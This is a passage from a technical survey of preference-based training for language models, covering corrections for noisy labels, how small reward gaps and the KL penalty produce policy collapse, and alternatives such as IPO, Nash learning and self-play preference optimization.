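Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the standard reward model's performance by less than two points. This fits the calculation above, because picking the best of 20 responses depends only on their order, which random flips tend to preserve. DPO also depends on the size of the gaps, and the two corrections helped it much more. Smoothing made little difference to either. Qu and colleagues separately tested flip rates of 20, 30 and 40 percent on summaries and dialogue. On both tasks and at every rate, policies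 trained with rDPO had more wins than losses against plain DPO, while those trained with smoothing had fewer.

These experiments give the corrections an advantage, because the researchers flipped labels at random and at the same rate for every pair, as the methods assume. Real labeling errors are probably more common on close or difficult pairs.

### Robust losses and smoothed data

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid assuming a flip rate. Their method, DPO-PRO, is *distributionally robust*, meaning that it prepares for the worst case within a range of possibilities. If q is the recorded preference probability for a pair, the method considers every probability p that satisfies

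(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

and trains on whichever gives the current model the highest loss. The developer sets ρ, which controls the width of the range.

With ρ at 0.1, a recorded probability of 0.8 leads to a learned probability of 0.67. For a recorded probability of 0.6, the range runs from about 0.45 to 0.75, which includes 0.5, so the best gap is exactly zero. The method removes small gaps that sampling error could have produced, but it also removes real majorities of 60 percent. It cannot help when a pair has just one label, because q is then 0 or 1, the range has no width, and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The method needs several votes per pair, or an AI judge that gives probabilities.

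Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with 30 and 60 percent of the labels flipped, using a reward model to compare the trained policy's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. With ρ at 0.1, the win rate fell from 27.2 percent without flips to 27.0 percent with 30 percent flips and 24.1 percent with 60 percent. Ordinary DPO's win rate fell from 29.8 to 28.2 and 21.8 percent. At this value of ρ, the robust method had a higher win rate than DPO only when most of the labels were wrong, although smaller values also beat DPO without flips. On a second task, in which a language model wrote reward functions for a maternal health phone service, the robust method won 64 percent of comparisons with 30 percent flips, while DPO won 45 percent. Without flips, the robust method won only 35 percent and DPO won 55 percent, so the robust method can perform worse when the labels are good.

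Zhu and colleagues' remedy, *iterative data smoothing*, changes the labels instead of the loss. After each pass through the data, it moves every label part of the way toward the model's current prediction. In their example, the model soon learns the average result of the 1,000 comparisons, and those labels settle near the true probability. The single comparison has barely moved the scores by then, so its label drifts toward 50 percent before the model can fit it. The method assumes that a response with very few comparisons should keep roughly its initial score. This is cautious, but it means that the score of a good response rises little if the response is rarely compared.

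### Correcting individual labels

Other recent methods try to identify wrong labels. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM represents each response by its position in a language model's feature space and is based on the assumption that similar responses should have similar labels. During training, it leaves out a fixed share of the data, where labels differ most from those of similar responses. With 20 percent of labels flipped, this reduced the mean squared error of predictions from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. These tests used ratings that the researchers had converted to "high" or "low", not comparisons.

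*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) keeps all the data but allows each label to be correct, flipped or uninformative. The method measures how much more the policy being trained favors the chosen response than the starting policy does. If the policy has clearly shifted toward the chosen response, training reinforces the label. If it has clearly shifted away, training partly reverses the label, and if it has barely shifted, training keeps the shift small. Because these judgments are unreliable at first, the method begins as ordinary DPO and phases in the corrections.

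With 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels flipped, a small model trained this way beat one trained by DPO on unflipped data in 67, 66, 71 and 62 percent of comparisons. rDPO's figures were 49, 47, 35 and 27 percent, far worse than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The benchmark has only 80 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about five points, which probably explains why the method did best with 20 percent flipped.

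Qu and colleagues train a small network to assign a weight to each comparison. The network learns from a consistency check, in which a program translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and the policy should still prefer the same response. On summaries with 20 percent of labels flipped, the network gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. On dialogue with 40 percent flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely separated correct labels from flipped ones.

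All three methods rely on patterns in the data or in the model's own judgments, so they can miss a systematic bias. If most annotators reward flattery, the labels that favor less flattering responses look wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when noise resembles a genuine pattern.

### When the "noise" is a minority

A method that treats disagreement as error can remove minority views. Filtering out cycles has the same problem, but this one can affect any contested pair. Eight of the ten annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B, and none makes a mistake. A developer who assumed a flip rate of 20 percent and applied rDPO would get a corrected preference rate for A of (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1, as if all ten preferred A. The gap between the scores of A and B would then grow without limit. Wang and colleagues' loss does the same, because their theory assumes that one response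 in every pair is preferred with certainty and that a vote for the other is therefore a mistake.

Defenders of these corrections can reply that the problem is the assumed flip rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues allow the true preference probability to take any value. Random flips make the minority look larger than it is, and their correction restores its real size if ε includes only slips. But nobody can tell from the labels alone how many slips there were. A recorded preference of 68 percent could come from a true preference of 80 percent with 20 percent flips, from unanimous agreement with 32 percent flips, or from a 68 percent majority with no flips. Testing the settings on held-out labels helps little, because those labels contain the same mixture of slips and real disagreement.

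Cho and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating some pairs as uninformative instead of wrong. They checked this on MultiPref, which has several human judgments per pair. The average weight on "uninformative" was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most of them declared a tie. The weights rose in the expected order, but the differences are small. The method also put an average weight of 0.27 on "flipped" when the researchers had flipped only 5 percent of the labels. The excess may include natural errors, but it may also include choices that people meant. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights guide training and do not establish which labels are wrong.

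Better data would help more than another loss function. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger and training the reward model to give the stronger one a larger score gap. The size of a gap would then depend less on how many people agreed. However, the experiments used AI-generated scores and labels, not human answers.

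Asking the same annotators each question twice would also show how common slips are. Someone who slips 20 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will contradict themselves on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of the repeated questions. Prolific plans such a study to measure how much of the unexplained 34 percent is inconsistency. However, repetition would not expose a bias, because a person who falls for flattery once will probably do so again.

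## How a small gap in scores becomes a nearly deterministic policy

Training can turn a small difference between two responses' scores into a very large difference in how often users see each response, even if the score difference arose by chance. *Policy collapse* means that a policy puts nearly all of its probability on one or a few responses, a greater concentration than the preferences support.

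### Dividing the gap by β

The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. Dividing one response's probability by another's removes the rescaling constant:

π⋆(y)/π⋆(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β). A gap of 0.2 multiplies them by 1.2 if β is 1, by 7.4 if β is 0.1, and by 55 if β is 0.05.

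*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes a population split evenly between two responses. The two scores should be equal, but a limited sample or imperfect training can easily give one response a slight lead. The optimized policy then gives that response almost every time, which leaves half the population unsatisfied. For example, if the two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.05, a chance gap of 0.2 makes the policy give one of them 98 percent of the time. With 100 labels, sampling error often produces a gap that large. It would take about 3,300 labels on this one pair to reduce the typical gap to one that only doubles the odds.

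The ten annotators' fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. If the starting policy gives each response a third of the time, the best policies are as follows.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 24.8% | 32.5% |
| 0.1 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Six of the ten annotators prefer C to A, but at β = 0.1 the policy outputs A 15 times as often as C. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow this way during policy training.

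### A perfect reward model does not prevent it

Suppose that a reward model fits the preferences between two responses exactly. The gap then equals the log-odds of the preference, and dividing it by β raises the odds to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the result for a response that a share p of people prefer:

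π⋆(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the population's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the policy gives the more popular of two responses that start equally likely.

| Share who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9999% |
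| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

These figures assume scores on the Bradley-Terry scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so values of β are comparable only between systems that scale rewards the same way.

A KL penalty can keep every response's probability above zero and still leave some probabilities too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the KL-penalized optimum gives every response a nonzero probability if the starting policy does, but it also concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues give the example of a score gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one then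 grow by a factor of e^100, or more than 10^43, so no user would ever see the lower-scoring response.

As β approaches zero, the policy converges to giving only the highest-scoring response. Liu and colleagues point out that this happens whether or not the group has a Condorcet winner. The ten annotators have none, and the policy still converges to A. In the group that ranked D, E and F, the Condorcet winner is D, but the policy converges to E.

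### What the starting model contributes

Setting β to 1 stops the amplification but gives the starting model more influence. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this influence can also erase a preference. At β = 1, the final odds are the starting odds times the preference odds. If 60 percent of people prefer y to y′ but the starting model gives y′ 99 times as often, the trained policy still gives y only about 1.5 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call it *preference collapse* when the policy virtually ignores the minority's preference, or even the majority's. Replacing the KL divergence with another distance measure from the same family does not remove the problem.

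To find out how lopsided starting models are, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. For both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments), so if each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely.

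This measurement exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it compares exact wordings. A long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one, so a particular long answer that recommends tea may be a thousand times less likely than a particular short one that recommends coffee, even if the model recommends both drinks equally often.

The starting odds and the score gap can favor different responses. Suppose a starting policy gives C 80 percent of the time and A and B 10 percent each. A scores 0.27 higher than C, but C starts with an advantage of 8 to 1. The two effects balance when β is 0.27/ln 8, or about 0.13. The trained policy gives C most often when β is above that value and A most often when it is below. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a simulation with two good responses. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched from one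 response to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### A policy that reproduces the preferences

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make the policy match the reward model's preferences. Their target is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)), where the sum runs over all responses z

For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry probability, so a 60 to 40 preference gives a 60 to 40 policy. Training adds an unknown term R(π(y)) to each response's score r(y) and maximizes the sum of π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))] over all responses.

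1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must not help. The expression r(y) + R(π) + π · dR/dπ therefore has the same value for every response.
2. At the target policy, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + π · dR/dπ = −log π + constant.
3. The left side is the derivative of π · R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

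The constants have no effect on the best policy. C₁ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, and the last term adds C₂ for each response regardless of its probability. Only −log π matters, and its average is the *Shannon entropy* H(π), a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The matching objective is therefore

average of r(y) + H(π)

This is equivalent to the usual KL-penalized objective with β at 1 and a starting policy that gives every response equally often.

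The policy matches the reward model, which may not reflect what people prefer. For the ten annotators, it gives A 42.7 percent of the time and C 32.5 percent, although most of them prefer C. The method also assigns some probability to every possible string of text, and nearly all strings are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, the model produced unreadable text. Its *perplexity*, which is low when each token is predictable, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF.

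They therefore developed a conditional version, which uses the entropy term when the starting model gives a response at least a certain probability and the ordinary KL penalty otherwise. They tested both methods on the HH-RLHF dataset and measured the average KL divergence between the policy's relative preference for two sampled responses and the reward model's. The conditional version reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

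The match was still poor. A policy would have a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave a response to which the reward model assigned a 21 percent chance. In the Llama test, Xiao and colleagues also measured a fall in entropy from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average response length rose from 108 to 254. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method brings the policy closer to the reward model, but it doesn't show that the output became more varied.

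### Separate controls for variety and for the starting model

Slocum and colleagues change the balance in a more flexible way. The KL penalty does two jobs, since

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π) + average of log π₀(y)

The entropy term favors variety, and the second term favors responses that the starting model considers likely. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, β. *Soft preference learning* gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximizes

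average of r(y) + α · H(π) + β · average of log π₀(y)

The best policy is then proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). Setting α = β gives the usual formula. When α = 1, the policy keeps the odds that the scores imply, and a small β limits the starting model's influence. The table shows the difference for the ten annotators.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
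| KL penalty, β = 1 | 13.0% | 7.6% | 79.4% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 65.2% | 0.3% | 34.5% |
| Separate weights, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 39.7% | 23.1% | 37.2% |

With a single weight, the developer can reduce the starting model's influence only by amplifying the gaps between scores.

The usual way to get more varied text from a trained model is to raise its *temperature*, which flattens the probabilities over possible next tokens. Soft preference learning instead flattens the probabilities over whole responses, so the best response remains the most likely. When Slocum and colleagues generated two-sentence stories about a doctor, a model trained with DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings of non-words. Soft preference learning varied the names and family relationships with much less damage to the text.

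They also compared the methods on 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, using three measures of variety and three of quality. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature in all nine combinations. More elaborate sampling methods narrowed the gap, but soft preference learning still beat all of them in six combinations. Quality fell as α increased, and the best results came from values between β and 1, where the policy still favored the majority more than its size would justify.

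### Why DPO can ignore the penalty

A finite gap gives the developer some control, because a large enough β keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that DPO can lose this control entirely. Write h for the change in the log-odds between the chosen response y and the rejected response y′ since the start of training:

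h = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))

DPO's loss is −log σ(βh). If y wins every comparison with y′, this loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as a reward model's loss does. The optimum therefore gives y′ zero probability for any β. A larger β only makes the loss approach zero at a smaller h.

Annotators can all choose the same response even when the population is divided. If 80 percent of the population prefers y, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose it 51 percent of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous, so the KL penalty has no effect on DPO's formal optimum for almost every pair in them.

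Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less vulnerable because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. If the gap stops at 3, the policy's odds change by a factor of 20 at β = 1, and a larger β reduces that factor. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection. Developers can still stop training early, but then the final policy depends on the length of training as well as on β.

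DPO can also lower the probability of both responses in a pair, because its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case where this happens because a limited set of possible policies makes training extrapolate wrongly to responses outside the dataset. In the paper's analysis, DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but a large β makes the policy less able to learn which responses are better.

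### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' solution is to maximize preference probabilities instead of log-odds. A response's score then becomes its Borda score, or average win rate. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the resulting policy as

π⋆(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(Borda score of y / β)

Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so training can never multiply the odds between two responses by more than e^(1/β). The method, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), doesn't need to estimate the scores, because minimizing a simple loss on each comparison leads to the same policy:

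loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss always falls as h increases, but this one rises again once h passes 1/(2β). If the labels are evenly split, half of them pull h toward 1/(2β) and the other half toward −1/(2β), so the average loss is lowest at h = 0.

The table compares the two methods for a pair of responses that start out equally likely.

| Share who prefer y | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
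|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 51% | 88% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% | 57% | 99.9999% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

IPO restores the developer's control, but a small β still produces a nearly deterministic policy. Comparing the two methods at equal β also overstates IPO's advantage. When people are almost evenly divided, log-odds change about four times as fast as the scores IPO uses, so IPO behaves like DPO with a β about four times as large. The important difference is in the last row, where DPO's optimum is 100 percent for every value of β.

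For the ten annotators, IPO at β = 0.1 produces response A 56 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for standard RLHF. Response A is still the most likely because IPO also ranks responses by Borda score.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with three or four possible responses. At every β, DPO gave a response that won all its comparisons a probability approaching 1 and pushed the probability of a response that never won to zero. IPO stayed close to the uniform starting policy when β was large. In another test, one response beat each of the other three 75 percent of the time, and a second response beat a weak rival 99 percent of the time. IPO chose the first response and DPO the second. DPO's choice is puzzling because the first response also has the highest Borda score, so a DPO policy trained to its optimum on equal numbers of comparisons should have chosen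 it too. The discrepancy may reflect the particular sample or incomplete training.

Later papers found problems that a finite target does not solve. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still give the rejected response more often than the chosen one. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen response by e^5, or about 148. If the starting model gives the rejected response more than 148 times as often as the chosen one, the rejected response remains more likely. Xiao and colleagues' measurements suggest that differences of that size may be common between responses of different lengths.

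*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO for controlling only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. Both probabilities could fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent without changing that ratio, and the rest of the probability could go to responses that nobody has compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tested a policy with a single adjustable parameter on three responses, where one pair was compared ten times as often as each of the others. DPO and IPO both ranked the responses in the wrong order. These are theoretical results and small synthetic tests, so they show how IPO can fail but not how often it does in large language models.

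### Lost variety and its possible causes

Several studies have found that trained language models give a narrower range of responses than people do. Santurkar and colleagues, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that models often assigned more than 99 percent probability to the dominant opinion on a question. Kobak and colleagues, cited by Slocum and colleagues, analyzed academic papers and found that words typical of ChatGPT became far more common after its release. That increase also depends on how people use ChatGPT to write papers, and it cannot show which stage of training made the model favor those words.

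Slocum and colleagues' own tests are more informative about the cause. They asked models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability each model assigned to its answers with how often those answers were correct. DPO made a model more overconfident than it was before preference training, and a higher entropy weight corrected this while keeping accuracy similar. Supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, cannot explain the added overconfidence, because the starting model had already gone through it. However, the model had only 7 billion parameters, and the test does not show how much of the sameness in commercial chatbots comes from preference training.

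Supervised tuning can still reduce variety before preference training begins. If imitating a narrow set of answers cuts one style from 10 percent of responses to 1 percent, preference training has to give that style a higher score to bring it back. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize that when two responses have equal rewards, the KL-penalized optimum preserves their starting odds at every β. If two correct solutions earn the same reward and one starts out 15 times less likely than the other, that ratio doesn't change.

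A slight preference for familiar text among annotators could make the problem worse. Suppose it adds a bonus of c · log π₀(y) to each response's score. The policy formula then raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + c/β. If c and β are both 0.05, that power is 2, and starting odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. Yet annotators would choose the more familiar of the two responses only 53 percent of the time. The policy would become much narrower even if the reward model captured this preference perfectly.

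Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximizing the average reward and argues that the penalty opposes the resulting pressure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward without a penalty turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. The two explanations are compatible, because maximizing the average reward creates the pressure toward one response, and the KL penalty resists that pressure only by also tying the policy to the starting model.

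The 2026 paper studies idealized training in which the log-odds between two outcomes change at a steady rate. In a simple version, each response's log-probability grows at a rate equal to its score minus the average score. After training for time t, the odds between two responses have changed by a factor of exp(t × score gap), the same factor as at the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/t. Stopping early without the penalty would then have the same effect as keeping it, and training longer would be like lowering β.

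The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes with probabilities proportional to their rewards. This makes sense when zero reward has a clear meaning, such as a wrong answer. It doesn't suit Bradley-Terry scores, which have no fixed zero. Scores of 2 and 1 would give odds of 2 to 1, but adding 10 to both would change the odds to 12 to 11.

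GX-Chen and colleagues also examined reversing the KL penalty. Standard training uses the *reverse* KL, KL(π ‖ π₀), and many researchers expect the *forward* KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), to preserve more variety. Under the forward penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest score. For the ten annotators and a uniform start, this policy gives A 84 percent of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 93 percent under the standard penalty. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty gives A 98 percent of the time, so in this example it reduces the concentration on A but doesn't prevent collapse.

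Their own method changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good response and picks as an anchor, z, the good response that the starting model is most likely to give. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · log(π₀(z)/π₀(y))

In the formula for the best policy, the π₀(y) in this reward cancels the starting probability, so all good responses become equally likely. With a threshold of zero and the starting policy that gives C 80 percent of the time, the method would give A and C about half the time each at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improved quality and variety in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. But the result depends heavily on the threshold, because two responses with almost the same score can have very different probabilities if one is just above the threshold and the other just below.

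### When concentration is desirable

If a question has one correct answer, a policy should give that answer nearly every time. If 80 percent of annotators choose the correct answer, a policy that matches their choices will be wrong a fifth of the time, while a policy trained with a small β will almost never be wrong. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues aim to match preferences only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Slocum and colleagues also note that favoring the majority can filter out random labeling errors.

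Experiments on reasoning suggest that some concentration of the policy helps. In tests on a small model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL penalty worked better for math than the forward one, probably because the forward penalty kept the policy more varied than was useful. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) modifies DPO to concentrate the policy further, citing evidence that more concentrated policies often perform better.

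Variety becomes more useful when the model can try a problem many times, because a policy that always tries the most popular method will keep failing on a problem that requires another one. Slocum and colleagues found that standard DPO did best on easy and medium math problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10 percent, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's 128-attempt result.

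The number of attempts also matters when people want different things. Suppose that 80 percent of users want response y, the rest want y′, and the model cannot tell the two groups apart. Always giving y satisfies 80 percent of users. Giving y 80 percent of the time and y′ 20 percent of the time would satisfy only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent, although it would sometimes give the minority what they want. If each user instead saw two independently drawn responses, this mixed policy would satisfy 84 percent, while always giving y would still satisfy 80 percent. Deliberately showing one of each would satisfy everyone.

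## Training on pairwise preferences without a score

Most of the methods described so far give each response a score, even if only implicitly, and differ in how strongly the score influences the policy. Other methods work directly with preference probabilities. They don't need to rank the responses, so they can handle cyclic preferences.

### A game between two policies

Suppose that two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt and a randomly drawn annotator chooses between the answers. The chance that π wins is

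P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′), where y comes from π and y′ from π′

A response counts as winning half the time against itself. The objective for each policy is to win as often as possible. The game is in *equilibrium* when changing either policy alone would not make it win more often.

With a finite set of responses, an equilibrium always exists. Let v be the highest win rate that the first policy can guarantee against any opponent. In 1928, von Neumann proved that in a game like this, the second policy can keep the first's win rate from exceeding v if both may randomize. The second policy's best guarantee is therefore 1 − v. Both policies have the same options, so their best guarantees are equal and v is one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every rival, and this policy is called a maximal lottery.

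In Swamy and colleagues' formula for three responses in a cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is how far the winner's preference probability exceeds one half.

| Response | Margin between the other two | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | B over C: 0.1 | 20% |
| B | C over A: 0.1 | 20% |
| C | A over B: 0.3 | 60% |

Against this mix, the three responses have the following win rates:

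- A: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.5
- B: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5
- C: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5

Against this mix, no single response wins more than half the time, so no mixture of responses does either. C needs a large share because A beats B by a margin of 0.3. A rival that always gives A gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from the 20 percent of cases where the mix gives B. C beats A by only 0.1, so the mix must give C 60 percent of the time to cancel that gain.

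When β is small, reward-based training produces a policy that always gives A, which loses to C by 60 to 40. No response beats the mix, but annotators who compared it directly with A would be evenly divided. The mix also does not reliably raise average utility. Compared with always giving A, it lowers the average from 0.76 to 0.45 in the first of the three sets of utilities considered earlier, raises it from 0.44 to 0.74 in the second, and lowers it from 0.76 to 0.58 in the third.

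Unlike the reward model's ranking, the equilibrium depends only on the preference probabilities, not on which comparisons the dataset contains. Adding three paraphrases of C to the ten annotators' comparisons moved B from last to first in that ranking. At the equilibrium, the four versions of C would still receive a combined 60 percent of the probability.

### When one response takes everything

Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium policy always gives the same response if there is a Condorcet winner and mixes responses if there isn't. A policy that always gives the same response can be an equilibrium only if no other response beats it, and without ties that response must be the Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner exists, any policy that sometimes gives another response loses to it on average, so the equilibrium is unique. For the group that ranked D,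 E and F, the equilibrium policy therefore always gives D, the Condorcet winner, while the reward model ranks E first.

Removing the score can make a policy less varied, because the equilibrium policy always gives a response that beats every other, even by a bare majority. In the example where 51 to 53 percent of annotators prefer y₄ to each of three other responses, the policy gives y₄ every time. With two responses and a 51 to 49 split, it also gives the more popular one every time, whereas reward-based training at β = 0.1 would give that response only 60 percent of the time.

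The equilibrium is a mix only when the group has no Condorcet winner. The lack of a winner becomes more common as responses are added, at least under random rankings. Liu and colleagues show that such a mix contains at least three responses, all from the top layer of the preferences, but it can omit some of that layer. In one of their examples, three responses beat one another in a loop by two to one, and a fourth beats one of them and loses to the other two by the same margin. The fourth response is part of a cycle, but the equilibrium excludes it because it wins only 44 percent of the time against an even mix of the other three.

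### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turned the game into a training method for language models. It works as follows:

1. Train a *preference model* on the recorded comparisons. It reads the prompt and two responses together and estimates the probability that people prefer the first.
2. Add a KL penalty for each player, so that π maximizes P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀) while π′ minimizes it.
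3. Generate a response from the current policy and one from an opponent, and let the preference model compare them.
4. Make the policy's winning responses more likely, but limit how far it moves in one step, then repeat from step 3.

The step limit matters because jumping straight to the best reply can send the policy around the cycle. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply Nash learning to image generators and write out an update called *mirror descent*. In the notation used here, with step size λ, it is

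πₜ₊₁(y) is proportional to πₜ(y)^(1 − λβ) · π₀(y)^(λβ) · exp(λ · P(y ≻ πₜ))

The first two factors keep the new policy close to the current one and to the starting one. The third favors responses that beat the current policy.

When the policy stops changing, the step size cancels out. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the resulting condition as

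π⋆(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π⋆) / β)

This resembles the formula for reward-based training, but the score is the response's win rate against the final policy. If the policy gives A too often, C's win rate rises and B's falls, which pushes the policy back toward a balance. IPO also uses win rates but measures them against a fixed set of responses, so it lacks this correction.

The table compares the three methods for the ten annotators. Each method starts from a policy that gives each response a third of the time. Each cell lists the percentages for A, B and C.

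| β | Standard reward model | IPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7, 24.8, 32.5 | 35.6, 31.1, 33.3 | 35.4, 31.0, 33.5 |
| 0.1 | 93.4, 0.4, 6.2 | 56.3, 14.8, 28.9 | 38.6, 17.4, 44.0 |
| 0.01 | 100, 0, 0 | 99.9, 0, 0.1 | 22.4, 18.0, 59.6 |

As β falls, the first two methods collapse to A, while Nash learning approaches 20, 20 and 60 percent. The penalty biases Nash learning, which at β = 0.1 still gives A nearly twice as often as the unpenalized equilibrium would. This bias does little harm here, because C, the best reply to that policy, beats it only 52 percent of the time. C beats IPO's policy 54 percent of the time and the reward model's 59 percent.

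Munos and colleagues tested the method on text summarization. They trained the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model, varying the weight on the starting model from 0 (pure self-play) to 1. According to an AI judge based on Google's PaLM 2, weights from 0.125 to 0.375 worked best, and the resulting policies also beat a standard RLHF baseline. However, Munos and colleagues caution that because their method learned from a preference model and the baseline from a reward model, a full comparison must also consider how good each of these models was.

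### Self-play with one policy

Training two language models against each other is expensive and often unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one model is enough. Suppose both models start with the same policy and use the same update rule. They receive the same feedback, because a win for one is a loss for the other and the game treats them identically. They therefore make the same update at every step and remain identical, so a single policy playing against itself goes through the same sequence of updates.

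Their method, *self-play preference optimization* (SPO), needs neither a reward model nor a second player:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Have a person, an AI judge or a learned preference model compare them in pairs.
3. Give each response a reward equal to its share of wins.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, then sample again.

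Each response still receives a number, but that number is valid only against the policy's current output. For the ten annotators, the response with the highest reward changes as the policy changes, as it did when the scores were repeatedly refitted. A reward model fitted only once would keep giving A the highest reward.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over training approaches the maximal lottery if the update rule has *no regret*, meaning that its average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If one response clearly beats the rest, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of the usual 1/√T. The guarantee covers only the average, and the last policy may still be circling when training stops. Using the average with a language model could mean storing many versions of the model and picking one at random for each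 answer.

### What the SPO experiments found

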